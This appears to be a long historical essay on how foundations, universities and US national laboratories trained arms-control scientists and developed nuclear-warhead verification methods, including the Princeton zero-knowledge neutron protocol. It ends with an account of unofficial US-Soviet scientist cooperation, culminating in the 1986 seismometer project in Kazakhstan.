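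Li Bin began his career at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, which does theoretical work for China's nuclear weapons program, and he directed its arms-control division. He went to MIT and Princeton on a MacArthur Foundation fellowship. He later became the founding director of the arms-control program at Tsinghua University, where he was a professor of international relations, and wrote a book on the theory and analysis of arms control. In 2011 he joined the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. He also sat on the board of *Science & Global Security*.

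Training abroad could be cheap. In 2003 MacArthur gave Tsinghua $50,000 over two years to train graduate students, junior researchers and officials in arms control. Cornell received more than twenty times as much in the same round. The money was useful because someone in Beijing could already run the course. Neither Fetter nor Li Bin made his career in a physics department.

### Paying for posts that would last

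Fellowships end after a year or two, so a centre funded by them has to keep raising money. To avoid this, the Ford Foundation gave Harvard a $4 million endowment in 1977 for a permanent centre at the Kennedy School of Government, according to *$4 Million Granted to Kennedy School* in The Harvard Crimson. Harvard would invest the money and use the income to fund the centre indefinitely. The school's associate dean said in *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence* that the centre would no longer have to do "job shop" studies for the government or depend on outside grants that might stop each year.

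In December 1978 Ford offered Cornell a smaller endowment. Ford would give $500,000 if Cornell added $250,000 and also paid the program $30,000 a year, an amount that would rise as the university's budget grew. At a 5% return, the $750,000 would earn $37,500 a year. With Cornell's payment, the program would receive $67,500 a year, not far below the $80,000 a year of the first grant. Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, accepted and promised to look for more endowment.

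Cornell never made the annual payments, and in 1983 one of its vice presidents wrote in a memo that the university might be "delinquent" over the additional endowment too. Members of the program were still asking for the money in 2016. The university gave the program some office space and administrative help, but this support shrank over the years. By the 1990s Ford had moved on to domestic causes, and its staff had little reason to pursue a promise made to their predecessors. The contract was also unclear about whether the payment should follow inflation or the university's budget, but this hardly mattered because Cornell was not paying even the original $30,000, worth nearly $150,000 a year by 2025.

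The MacArthur Foundation, a Chicago charity that entered the field in the 1980s, began by spreading its money widely. Ruth Adams, a former editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, directed its program on peace and international cooperation for seven years and gave $133 million to 655 recipients, averaging about $200,000 each. The recipients included universities, individuals such as Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, and scholars in fields like anthropology that had paid little attention to security. *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, by Benedict, Platz and Schlater, attributes this policy to board member Jerome Wiesner. Many young people had avoided security after Vietnam, and Wiesner hoped that students and postdoctoral fellows would ask established scholars "rude questions".

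Some centres grew with this money. Benedict, who succeeded Adams, remembers Stanford's centre as tiny when MacArthur started supporting it. But the grants did little for anyone who needed a permanent job. MIT's program needed physicists who would stay. The MacArthur Foundation's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Defense and Arms Control Studies Program* lists six grants to it between 1992 and 2000, worth $793,000 in all, or less than $90,000 a year on average. One was $20,000 for a year's work on nuclear deterrence and relations with Russia, and another was $23,000.

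### MacArthur's offer of permanent posts

In 2002 the MacArthur Foundation tried to create the jobs themselves through its Science, Technology and Security Initiative. Its president, Jonathan Fanton, worried, as Doty and Bundy had thirty years earlier, that the scientists whom the Manhattan Project and the Cold War had drawn into public policy were leaving. "We need a successor generation", he said when the foundation announced the initiative. Judith Reppy of Cornell told Physics Today that her program had no doctoral candidates working on nuclear weapons. MacArthur's offer was more important because other foundations were pulling out of the field.

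In the summer of 2003, the MacArthur Foundation promised more than $50 million over six years (*MacArthur Launches $50 Million Science, Technology and Security Initiative*, 2003). It expected the money to create 10 tenured posts and 100 shorter positions for postdoctoral researchers and mid-career scientists. Nine American universities received grants. The foundation would pay for a new faculty post for its first years if the university committed to keeping it afterwards.

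| University | Award | New tenured post planned | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | $2.1 million | No | Expand an existing group working on missile defence, arms reductions and space |
| Princeton | $1.95 million | Two | Recruit in the physical and biological sciences |
| Illinois | $1.35 million | Yes | Extend an arms-control program to biological, chemical and cyber threats |
| Stanford | $1.35 million | No | Expand research on nuclear smuggling and the protection of nuclear material |
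| Georgia Tech | $1.25 million | Yes | Research on weapons of mass destruction |
| Maryland | $1.2 million | No | Rethink arms control around openness and disclosure |
| Carnegie Mellon | $1.16 million | Yes | Research on society's vulnerability to terrorism |
| Cornell | $1.11 million | Yes | Research on new kinds of weapons proliferation |
| Harvard | $0.95 million | No | Continue six fellowships on nuclear arms and security |

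Many universities used the money for people and positions they already had. This did not necessarily breach the terms, since the foundation itself described Harvard's grant as continuing existing fellowships. But the program was designed around new permanent jobs, and it paid for fewer of them than its headline suggested. The Daily Princetonian (2006) credits MacArthur's grant with bringing the astrophysicist Christopher Chyba to Princeton as co-director in 2005. Chyba had been running Stanford's centre, so his move did not increase the number of experts in the country.

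Cornell kept to the grant's terms and created a new post. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grant for Peace Studies Renewed* (2006), Kathleen Vogel, a specialist in biological weapons, was the first to hold it, while George Lewis, an expert on missile defence, took a new senior research position. The September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed had changed what universities and funders thought a security scientist should study. Carnegie Mellon used its money for research on dirty bombs, chemical attacks and cyber security. These were reasonable subjects, but a department could meet every condition of its grant without employing anyone who could verify compliance with a nuclear treaty.

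The foundation was willing to continue its support where a university had taken on a post. It later gave nearly $8 million more to Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Georgia Tech and Princeton, mostly for five years (MacArthur Foundation, *Four Research Universities Receive $8 Million in MacArthur Support*). The same initiative paid for a pilot of the Jefferson Science Fellowships, which placed scientists in the State Department (MacArthur Foundation, *MacArthur Supports New Science and Security Fellowship Program*).

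### Physicists among engineers, or among political scientists

Princeton's founders put their program in an engineering school, where a physicist could spend years on the physics of a treaty. Students had senior people to learn from and a steady supply of problems, but influence on policy depended on a few individuals with the right temperament and contacts. In 2001 the program moved to Princeton's school of public affairs. MIT reached a similar arrangement by placing a working group of full-time scientists inside a security studies program. Its members worked on missile defence and warhead reductions alongside political scientists who could tell them how a government was likely to respond to their findings.

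Harvard, Stanford and Cornell mixed the disciplines more thoroughly. Harvard's centre published *International Security*, a general journal of strategy, and students there learned how governments think about weapons. People from these centres reached higher office than Princeton's did. Carter, from Harvard, and William Perry, from Stanford, became Secretary of Defense. Fellows did not have to agree on what arms control was for. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg set out the rival views in Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation*, on the year to February 1977. They ranged from seeing arms control as a step towards disarmament or world law to seeing it as a cheaper and more reliable kind of military policy. He also described a less obvious benefit of negotiations, that they forced each country's own elites to think about limits they would otherwise have ignored.

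In Cornell's first large project, physicists and political scientists, most of them against the war, used open sources to study the American bombing of Indochina and its civilian casualties. They published the results as a book in 1972, and American military academies still had it on their reading lists in the twenty-first century.

Princeton's model looks stronger for training verification specialists, who need technical knowledge such as how thorium builds up as uranium decays. Both kinds of centre depended on a few senior people. A university that copied their organisation without hiring someone like von Hippel or Doty would probably have gained much less.

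### Programs that want disarmament

Princeton's program also differs from Harvard's in openly seeking to eliminate nuclear weapons. It does research in support of the 2017 UN treaty that bans them. Mian and von Hippel write that, for most of the time MacArthur has funded the program, its purpose has been to prepare young scientists to understand and challenge entrenched nuclear policies. Von Hippel co-founded the International Panel on Fissile Materials in 2006 to study weapon-usable uranium and plutonium, and he and Kurokawa call its members "policy activists".

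Critics regard this as technical advocacy. If a program is already committed to eliminating nuclear weapons, a senator who doubts a treaty has some reason to discount the program's finding that the treaty can be verified. Students may also adopt the program's position on nuclear weapons while learning its methods. And activists can propose terms that governments will not accept. The panel's draft cutoff treaty barred states from making weapons out of existing civilian and naval stocks, a provision the US government rejected because it did not expect the other permanent members of the Security Council to agree.

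The usual reply is that everyone in the field has commitments and that Princeton declares its own. Physicists who advise the government often do so in secret, so outsiders cannot check their work. Harvard's project on nuclear weapons and energy, which received $20.4 million from MacArthur between 1987 and 2021, worked mainly within the theory of nuclear deterrence, which is also a position. Funders have preferences too. In 2015, MacArthur's staff told two researchers who wanted to study complete nuclear disarmament to study stability at low numbers of weapons instead.

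Anyone can also check Princeton's calculations. An official who thinks disarmament is foolish can measure the thorium in a piece of uranium and get the same age. Fichtlscherer's results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to verify the dismantling of warheads soon, and he presented them at the disarmament advocates' own school. This is fairly good evidence that the program does not suppress bad news. It is weaker evidence that the program asks every question it should, because peer review can catch errors in a paper without revealing which questions researchers have neglected.

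## How national laboratories built verification methods and brought students in

A university physicist can date uranium with published half-lives and a small sample. Confirming that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead is harder, because governments let very few people near warheads. In the United States, Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of the weapons, Sandia engineers most of the other parts, and the Pantex plant in Texas assembles and dismantles the weapons. Their counterparts include Sarov in Russia, Aldermaston in Britain and the China Academy of Engineering Physics.

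No treaty has yet required inspectors to identify a warhead. According to Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013), the American and Russian arsenals shrank from more than 60,000 warheads to some 16,000 without anyone verifying what was inside the warheads. Inspectors instead counted the missiles, submarines and other systems that carried them. This works as long as each warhead is mounted on something that satellites can see. If a treaty also limited stored warheads, inspectors would have to check closed containers, and a host could cheat by handing over fakes for dismantlement and keeping the real weapons.

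### What a university could not do

University groups mostly practise on stand-ins for weapons. Princeton's researchers simulated inspections of the British Test Object, a set of nested shells that includes 7.75 kg of tungsten and no nuclear material. Such objects can mislead because uranium-235 gives off low-energy gamma rays that the rest of a weapon absorbs, so a detector that easily recognises plutonium may detect little from a uranium weapon. Oak Ridge National Laboratory therefore developed a system that can also fire neutrons into an object and record the response. Yan and Glaser report in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that the system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind test.

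The laboratories could also compare many weapons with one another. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell 2014), a Sandia presentation to American and Chinese specialists, describes trials of three detection methods on weapons and components at Pantex. The trials clearly distinguished different models by their radiation, but two weapons of the same model were very hard to tell apart. Tewell adds that experimenters need many similar and dissimilar items to find out how tight a tolerance they can set, and hardly anyone outside a weapons plant has that many.

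Secrecy was another obstacle. Only someone who knows a weapon's design can tell whether a measurement reveals it, and in the United States that person needs a security clearance. The government normally grants clearances only to American citizens, after a background investigation. So a visiting researcher from China can spend years on warhead verification at Princeton without learning how a method performs on an American warhead. An American student may not find out until a laboratory hires them.

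Britain had the same difficulty when it worked with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons and which Britain may not help to get them. The two countries built a mock bomb called Odin, with cobalt-60 and sodium-22 in place of plutonium, so that both teams could test equipment without discussing a real design. In December 2010 they rehearsed "managed access", which the UK government (2012) describes as letting uncleared visitors into sensitive facilities. People without clearances can learn inspection procedure from exercises like these, but they cannot learn how a warhead behaves from a cobalt source.

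### Recognising a warhead by its radiation

Laboratory scientists developed two main ways to recognise a warhead. An attribute measurement checks whether the object has certain agreed properties. For example, Sarov built a system called AVNG, with support from Los Alamos and Livermore, for the Trilateral Initiative, an effort by the United States, Russia and the IAEA from 1996 to 2002 to place surplus weapon material under inspection. It asked three questions:

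- Does the object contain plutonium?
- Does it contain more than 2 kg?
- Is there less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, as in plutonium made for weapons?

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) points out the weakness of this approach, which is that the host can tell from the agreed thresholds exactly which cheating will go unnoticed. Suppose a warhead held 4 kg of plutonium, which the US government has said would hypothetically be enough for one nuclear device. A host could remove 1.9 kg and still pass the test, and doing this to three warheads would give it enough for another device.

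A template measurement compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead of the same type. Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) sorts gamma rays into 16 energy ranges and compares the count in each with the reference's. Pantex had used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in containers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). Removing some of the plutonium should change the counts, so specialists generally consider templates harder to fool.

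However, a template contains secret data that somebody has to store between inspections. It is also reliable only if the reference warhead is genuine. Yan and Glaser suggest choosing this "golden warhead" at random from deployed missiles, because a state is unlikely to put fakes on missiles it relies on.

In the 1990s most research moved to attributes, partly because the two governments had not settled how to protect templates. The governments also needed to confirm that the plutonium going into a new Russian store at Mayak came from weapons. Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium already converted to unclassified shapes there, so nobody could check its origin and the measurements were unnecessary. In August 2000, at Los Alamos, American scientists showed Russian officials a system that checked six attributes. AVNG was still unfinished when the Trilateral Initiative ended, and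 Sarov did not demonstrate it to a joint Russian and American audience until June 2009.

### Why each side distrusts the other's equipment

Attribute and template systems both need an information barrier. Engineers use "certification" for the host's assurance that the system cannot leak secrets, and "authentication" for the inspector's assurance that it passes only real warheads. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron write in the Los Alamos paper *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that both parties need to trust the same system.

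The two needs conflict. Inspectors would like to take the equipment home and examine every part, but after one measurement it may still hold secret data, so the host will want to keep it. Between inspections it probably stays in the host's country, where the host has time to tamper with it. The inspector worries about a hidden trapdoor, such as a sequence of button presses that makes the equipment accept anything. The host worries about a side channel, such as faint radio signals that a listener outside the room could decode. Yan and Glaser call these concerns serious obstacles to adopting such systems. Programmable parts make the problem harder, as *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* notes, because a few lines of hidden code may be harder to find than an extra wire.

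Engineers tried several ways around this:

- A later American system used ordinary commercial parts. The builders bought them blind and chose among them at random, so that a saboteur could not know which ones to alter.
- The same builders replaced a battery-powered clock with two weak radioactive sources that decay at different speeds, since the ratio between them shows how much time has passed.
- Britain and Norway agreed on a design together, and in 2009 each country built a prototype.
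- Glaser and colleagues built a barrier around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. They also proposed storing templates on punched cards, with masks that let an inspector see some of the data, such as the total count in one energy range, while the rest stayed hidden. In TRIS the template is a single signed electronic file, and inspectors can never see any of it.

These measures make cheating harder to hide, but an inspector still has to accept a verdict computed from data they aren't allowed to see.

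### A proof that never measures the secret

Glaser wanted to avoid collecting the secret data at all. Over lunch he told David Dobkin, a computer scientist who was then dean of the faculty at Princeton, that he hoped to verify a warhead without learning anything about it. Dobkin replied that computer scientists called this a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Glaser read up on the subject and found Boaz Barak, a cryptographer at Microsoft Research. Robert Goldston, a fusion physicist and former director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, joined them.

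Their first paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, pouring the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to confirm that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts again. If the totals are equal, the bags almost certainly held equal numbers, but Bob cannot tell how many marbles came from each bag.

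In a warhead inspection, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A beam of high-energy neutrons passes through the closed container, and detectors behind it count how many get through. The counts form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray, and no host would show that picture to an inspector. So the host secretly adds counts to each detector beforehand, just enough that a genuine warhead will bring the detector to a total both sides have agreed on. That total is the number of neutrons the detector would count with no object in the beam, so a successful inspection produces a blank picture.

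The method works because of its detectors, which have no electronics to sabotage. Each is a tube of gel full of tiny superheated droplets, and a droplet set off by a neutron swells into a lasting bubble. Exposing a tube to neutrons before the inspection therefore preloads it with bubbles, which nobody should be able to tell apart from those formed during the inspection.

If the agreed total is 5,000 and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 1,200 bubbles at one position, an honest host preloads 3,800. A fake with less heavy metal lets more neutrons through and adds 1,700, which brings the total to 5,500. Such counts vary at random by about the square root of the total, here √5,000, or 71, so an excess of 500 is about seven standard deviations.

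| Secret preload | Object in the beam | Bubbles added | Final reading | Difference from 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800, to suit a genuine warhead | Genuine | 1,200 | 5,000 | None |
| 3,800, to suit a genuine warhead | Fake | 1,700 | 5,500 | 7 standard deviations too high |
| 3,300, to suit the fake | Fake | 1,700 | 5,000 | None |
| 3,300, to suit the fake | Genuine | 1,200 | 4,500 | 7 standard deviations too low |

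The third row shows how a host could cheat by preparing a detector to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which preloaded detectors go with the suspect item and which with the reference warhead. With one suspect item and one reference warhead, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the prepared detector is paired with the fake. The chance of this happening in all of five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

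The host must also let the preloads vary at random, as they naturally do when produced by exposure to neutrons. If every preload were exactly 3,800, the only variation would come from the 1,200 bubbles that the warhead's neutrons added, and repeated readings would scatter by about 35 instead of 71. An inspector who measured the scatter could then calculate the secret number, 1,200.

The three published the protocol in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), when it was still only a simulation. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), they had simulated a fake by replacing the tungsten in the British Test Object with lead of the same shape. With an agreed total of 1,000 bubbles, 60 to 65 detectors were enough for their simplest statistical test to miss the fake less than 1% of the time,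 but the test also flagged 5% of genuine items, which inspectors would have to test again. For *Nature* they raised the total to 5,000 and also simulated removing 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the whole, from the outer ring.

### From simulation to steel cubes

Sébastien Philippe, a Princeton graduate student, led the first experiment, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016). The team arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in a pattern that stood in for a warhead, hid them under an aluminium hood, and fired neutrons through them at a row of seven preloaded detectors. Each test combined ten exposures, for a total of about 1,200 bubbles per detector.

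The correct pattern gave readings that scattered around the agreed total as chance predicts. Philippe and colleagues then tested four fakes. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing one all produced readings that a genuine object would give less than once in a thousand trillion tests. The fourth fake had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and a genuine object would give a reading at least that far off about once in 75 tests. An inspector who rejected results with a probability below 5% would have caught this fake, but one who used a 1% threshold would have missed it. For differences this small, they recommend a tighter criterion or repeated testing.

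They also calculated a host's odds of cheating undetected in a larger inspection. Suppose a host presents nine fakes along with one genuine reference and prepares nine sets of detectors to suit the fakes. The cheating goes undetected if the inspector happens to give the reference the one proper set, a 1 in 10 chance. If a mismatch also has a 10% chance of going unnoticed in the noise, the host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. They thought this might already deter a host, and repeating the test lowers the probability.

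The experiment tested one orientation, one neutron energy and a few pieces of ordinary metal. Neutrons at that energy pass through different isotopes of uranium or plutonium in much the same way, so the test could miss a host swapping weapon-grade material for something less useful. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a 2015 talk at Los Alamos, Glaser and Goldston proposed adding neutrons of much lower energy. In their simulations, these could distinguish a ball with 93.7% plutonium-239 from one with 81.2%. Princeton University acknowledged in *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique* (2016) that nobody had yet worked out how to use such a neutron source safely on a real warhead in a way both sides would trust.

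Sandia specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control reviewed the proposal in detail and held a tabletop exercise on it in September 2014, less than three months after the *Nature* paper. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues accept that the method can show that several objects are alike, but point out that the objects could all match an empty container. Inspectors therefore need a reference they already trust, and they have to keep track of it between inspections. The reviewers saw no way around this problem, which affects every template method. Taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile only partly solves it, because someone still has to guard that warhead for years.

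Their other main objection is that a failed measurement gives away secrets. If the neutron source never switched on, the detectors would show the bare preload, from which an inspector could reconstruct an image of the warhead. If the warhead stood slightly out of place, its edges would appear as lines of high and low counts. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many. Sandia's reviewers suggested pooling the bubbles from all the detectors so that nobody could tell where they came from. Glaser, Barak and Goldston had already proposed mixing up the detectors before counting, for similar reasons. In the Los Alamos talk, Glaser and Goldston suggested that the inspector could photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host would privately check the detectors for secret information and then release them, and the inspector would compare them with the film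 to make sure nobody had altered them.

Sandia's reviewers liked the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it could be useful with other kinds of equipment. Later researchers have tried other physical methods. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), simulations suggested that slower neutrons could be used to compare the fissile part of a weapon directly. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies digital zero-knowledge proofs to warhead declarations. It uses hash functions, codes that fix a declaration so that nobody can alter it later. It combines an American standard with a Russian one so that neither country has to rely on the other's cryptography alone.

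### How the consortia brought students in

Philippe's experiment was part of a program that linked universities with the laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, paid for it. By 2015 the NNSA was supporting three university consortia on nonproliferation, led by Berkeley, North Carolina State and Michigan. The Michigan group, called the Consortium for Verification Technology, began in 2014 with 12 universities and nine national laboratories. Its successor started in 2019 with 14 universities and 13 laboratories or sites. It had $25 million over five years and a target of at least 200 students, or at most $125,000 per student, including the research. Sara Pozzi, the Michigan professor who directed both consortia, told the University of Michigan that many skilled people were retiring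 from the laboratories, and that most of the money would go to student fellowships, internships and travel.

A student usually worked with two supervisors, a professor and a laboratory scientist. Pozzi, in *The Consortium for Verification Technology Model for University and National Laboratory Collaboration*, writes that internships could last a year or two while students prepared their theses at a laboratory. A stay that long would also let the laboratory get to know a student before offering a job. By mid-2017 the consortium had also awarded 13 fellowships for laboratory staff to spend a week or two at a university, where they taught, gave seminars and sat on dissertation committees.

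Students trained on equipment that physics departments rarely own. Michigan's course on nuclear safeguards ended with a week at Oak Ridge, where students counted neutrons from fissile samples and measured nuclear material left in pipes and valves. In 2017 two scientists from Livermore and Sandia taught a course on dismantling weapons and the history of arms control treaties.

In measurement campaigns, students brought their own detectors to measure real weapon material. Michigan's consortium carried out the first university-led experiments on Category I material, which means uranium or plutonium in the amounts that need the strictest security, at a heavily guarded building on the former nuclear test site in Nevada. These visits were small. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *NCERC Provides Unique Opportunities for University Student Researchers* describes a week in July 2023 when five students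 and one faculty member from three consortia measured such material. The consortia had many times that number of students between them, so most would have trained on weaker sources and simulations.

Pozzi reports that between 60 and 86 students and postdoctoral researchers took part in the first consortium at any one time. Forty-five had graduated by mid-2017, and she expected at least 80 to graduate by the end. In 2019 the university said the consortium had recruited and trained nearly 300 students, which probably includes undergraduates who spent only a short time on a project.

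It is less clear how many students went to work at the laboratories, which was a main purpose of the consortia. Tabirian (2015) reports in *Universities, Labs Collaborate on Nonproliferation Tech, Talent Recruitment* that Berkeley's consortium had placed 30 students at national laboratories. Pozzi describes one student who ended up at a laboratory but gives no total. A funder could not calculate the cost of training one verification specialist from these numbers.

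In June 2024 the NNSA (2024) promised two consortia up to $5 million a year each for five years, and Michigan belonged to neither. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State takes part in four active consortia, according to its page *National Nuclear Security Administration University Consortia*.

| Consortium | Led by | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Science and Security Consortium | Berkeley | Nuclear science, technology and policy |
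| Consortium for Nuclear Forensics | Florida | Identifying nuclear material and where it came from |
| Enabling Technologies and Innovation 2.0 | Georgia Tech | Data science, new technologies, environmental analysis |
| Enabling Capabilities in Technology | Tennessee | Earth and atmospheric science, radiochemistry, reactors and fuel |

The Berkeley consortium launched its latest phase in March 2026 with nine universities and six laboratories. Michigan's consortium is not on the list. It may have ended after its five years, or it may continue without Pacific Northwest. No consortium on the list has treaty verification as its main subject. The NNSA wants these programs to help detect foreign weapons programs, stolen or diverted material and nuclear explosions. That work takes many of the same skills as treaty verification but does not require the United States to let anyone inspect its own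 warheads. Some of the older work continues. Pacific Northwest reports that its researchers have helped an MIT team test a data system with built-in cryptography for arms-control measurements on nuclear material.

### Weapons laboratories as judges

The laboratories had a conflict of interest. Their main work was designing and maintaining nuclear weapons, and arms control, especially a ban on testing, would restrict that work. But governments relied on them to judge whether arms-control limits could be verified.

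Critics could point out that the laboratories took sides on whether there should be a test ban at all. Edward Teller, who directed Livermore from 1958 to 1960, campaigned against a ban. In 1958 he published a popular book on nuclear weapons with Albert Latter, the RAND physicist who led the work on muffled explosions that became a standard argument that a ban was unverifiable. A later dispute was about reliability rather than verification. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore urged President Carter not to accept a complete ban, arguing that they needed tests to keep the weapons reliable. Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos for 25 years, disagreed in a letter to Carter written with Richard Garwin and J. Carson Mark.

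Critics also worry more broadly that someone can always think of another way to cheat. A laboratory that opposes a treaty can keep producing cheating scenarios, and if the details are secret, outsiders cannot judge how realistic they are. The NNSA also pays for much of the university research, so it can favour work on detecting other countries' programs over methods for inspecting American warheads.

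The laboratories can reply that people who design warheads are the best judges of whether a fake warhead would pass inspection and whether a measurement would reveal the design. The muffling theory also turned out to be partly right, though the physicists behind it opposed a test ban. Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, sat on the panel that endorsed the theory, and the Sterling test showed that the effect was real but weaker than predicted.

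Sandia's review of the zero-knowledge protocol also shows little sign of bias. Its objections are public, and anyone with the right training can check them. Princeton's own researchers had raised some of the same problems, and the reviewers praised the parts they thought useful. The NNSA had also helped pay for Philippe's experiment, which could make limits on warheads easier to verify.

Bias would therefore probably do more damage through judgements about how likely a state is to try a difficult evasion, or how much it would gain, than through the physics. Those judgements would be easier to exaggerate, and they depend partly on secret intelligence. Independent experts find them hard to challenge because critics without a clearance cannot see that evidence, and many people with one work for a laboratory or the government. JASON's members were a partial exception, since most held clearances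 but earned their living at universities.

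## Scientists' organisations and their unofficial US-Soviet experiments

Critics without a security clearance could not see the secret evidence behind official claims of Soviet cheating. In the 1980s a few of them got round this by taking their own instruments to the Soviet Union, helped by Soviet scientists who wanted the same treaties. They worked through unofficial dialogue, a practice then nearly thirty years old, in which experts from rival states hold talks or work together without representing their governments.

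### The organisations

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell founded the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs in 1957. The first one met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Scientists from both blocs came as individuals, though some advised their governments. A Soviet physicist could therefore try out an idea, or admit that an American had a point, without committing Moscow to anything. Gronlund credits the meetings with laying the groundwork for the 1963 test ban.

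Pugwash and its offshoot, Doty's study group, also influenced the 1972 treaty on missile defence. In 1964 American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that a determined enemy could defeat such defences, and that building them would push both sides to build more missiles. The Soviet scientists at first replied that defence was good and offence was bad, but the Americans slowly persuaded them. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel (1989) credits Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, two of the most senior Soviet scientists, with helping to persuade their government.

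Manhattan Project scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1945. In the 1980s it was a pressure group with a few thousand paying members, chaired by von Hippel. It could lobby Congress against the president's policy while planning joint work with Soviet scientists, which no government delegation could do. The National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control stayed closer to the government. Its members included Garwin and other physicists who had advised officials on weapons. In 1981 it began talks with a Soviet group to find opportunities to recommend to Washington. The committee could explore a proposal before any diplomat had to defend it. Von Hippel remembers its meetings as more formal than those of the FAS.

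The Soviet partner was the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, formed it in 1983, after President Reagan proposed a space-based missile defence. The committee wrote to American scientists to ask whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it had not, and its leaders flew to Moscow that November.

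Velikhov and his deputy Roald Sagdeev were both fusion physicists, and von Hippel says in his Columbia University interview that this was not a coincidence. The two countries had shared their fusion research since the 1950s because nobody expected it to make money soon. Both men spoke good English and knew Americans, and Velikhov wore a Princeton tie to meet his visitors at the airport. When the Soviet foreign minister's son joined the group with television cameras, the FAS's director, Jeremy Stone, feared that someone meant to exploit the visit and had von Hippel ask Velikhov to get rid of the cameras.

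Velikhov's committee could tell the Soviet leadership that copying Reagan's program would be a waste of money, something the ministries would not say. The Americans hoped the committee's members had influence but did not know whether they did. The Americans had never heard of Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985 and turned out to have Velikhov as an adviser.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

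On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration declined and suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests. In October, at a Copenhagen conference for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth, Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. Afterwards he asked von Hippel to look for a Western group that would do it.

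Von Hippel found three candidates, and in May 1986 Velikhov invited them to a workshop in Moscow. One was Jack Evernden, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, but the Reagan administration was not going to let a government agency take part. Another was Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international association of legislators, which would monitor a moratorium only if the United States joined it. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group whose physicist, Thomas Cochran, had been developing a similar plan. Cochran had brought the NRDC's board chairman, Adrian DeWind, who could commit the organisation on the spot. Velikhov sought his government's approval over a weekend, and he and DeWind signed an agreement on 28 May to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site.

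The NRDC had no seismologists, but the Parliamentarians had brought one, Charles Archambeau. The Defense Department had supported his graduate studies at Caltech during Vela Uniform. He and Jonathan Berger of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California recruited a team. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million, about $7 million in 2024 prices. The MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, the Ploughshares Fund and other private donors provided most of the American funding.

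Accounts of the dates differ. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) puts the workshop in May 1986 but in one passage gives 1985, which must be a slip because the moratorium had not yet begun. The Russian geophysicists Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) say in *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* that the Americans arrived in August 1986. But *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987), a scientific report on the project, gives 9 July for the first station, and the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported the installation on 14 July. The team therefore had instruments running six weeks after the signing.

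The speed mattered because Gorbachev had not yet consulted the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body. When he did, hardliners objected to letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activity while the United States gave nothing in return. Gorbachev then wondered aloud to Velikhov whether they should stop. Velikhov, by his own account to von Hippel, replied that the foreigners were already there.

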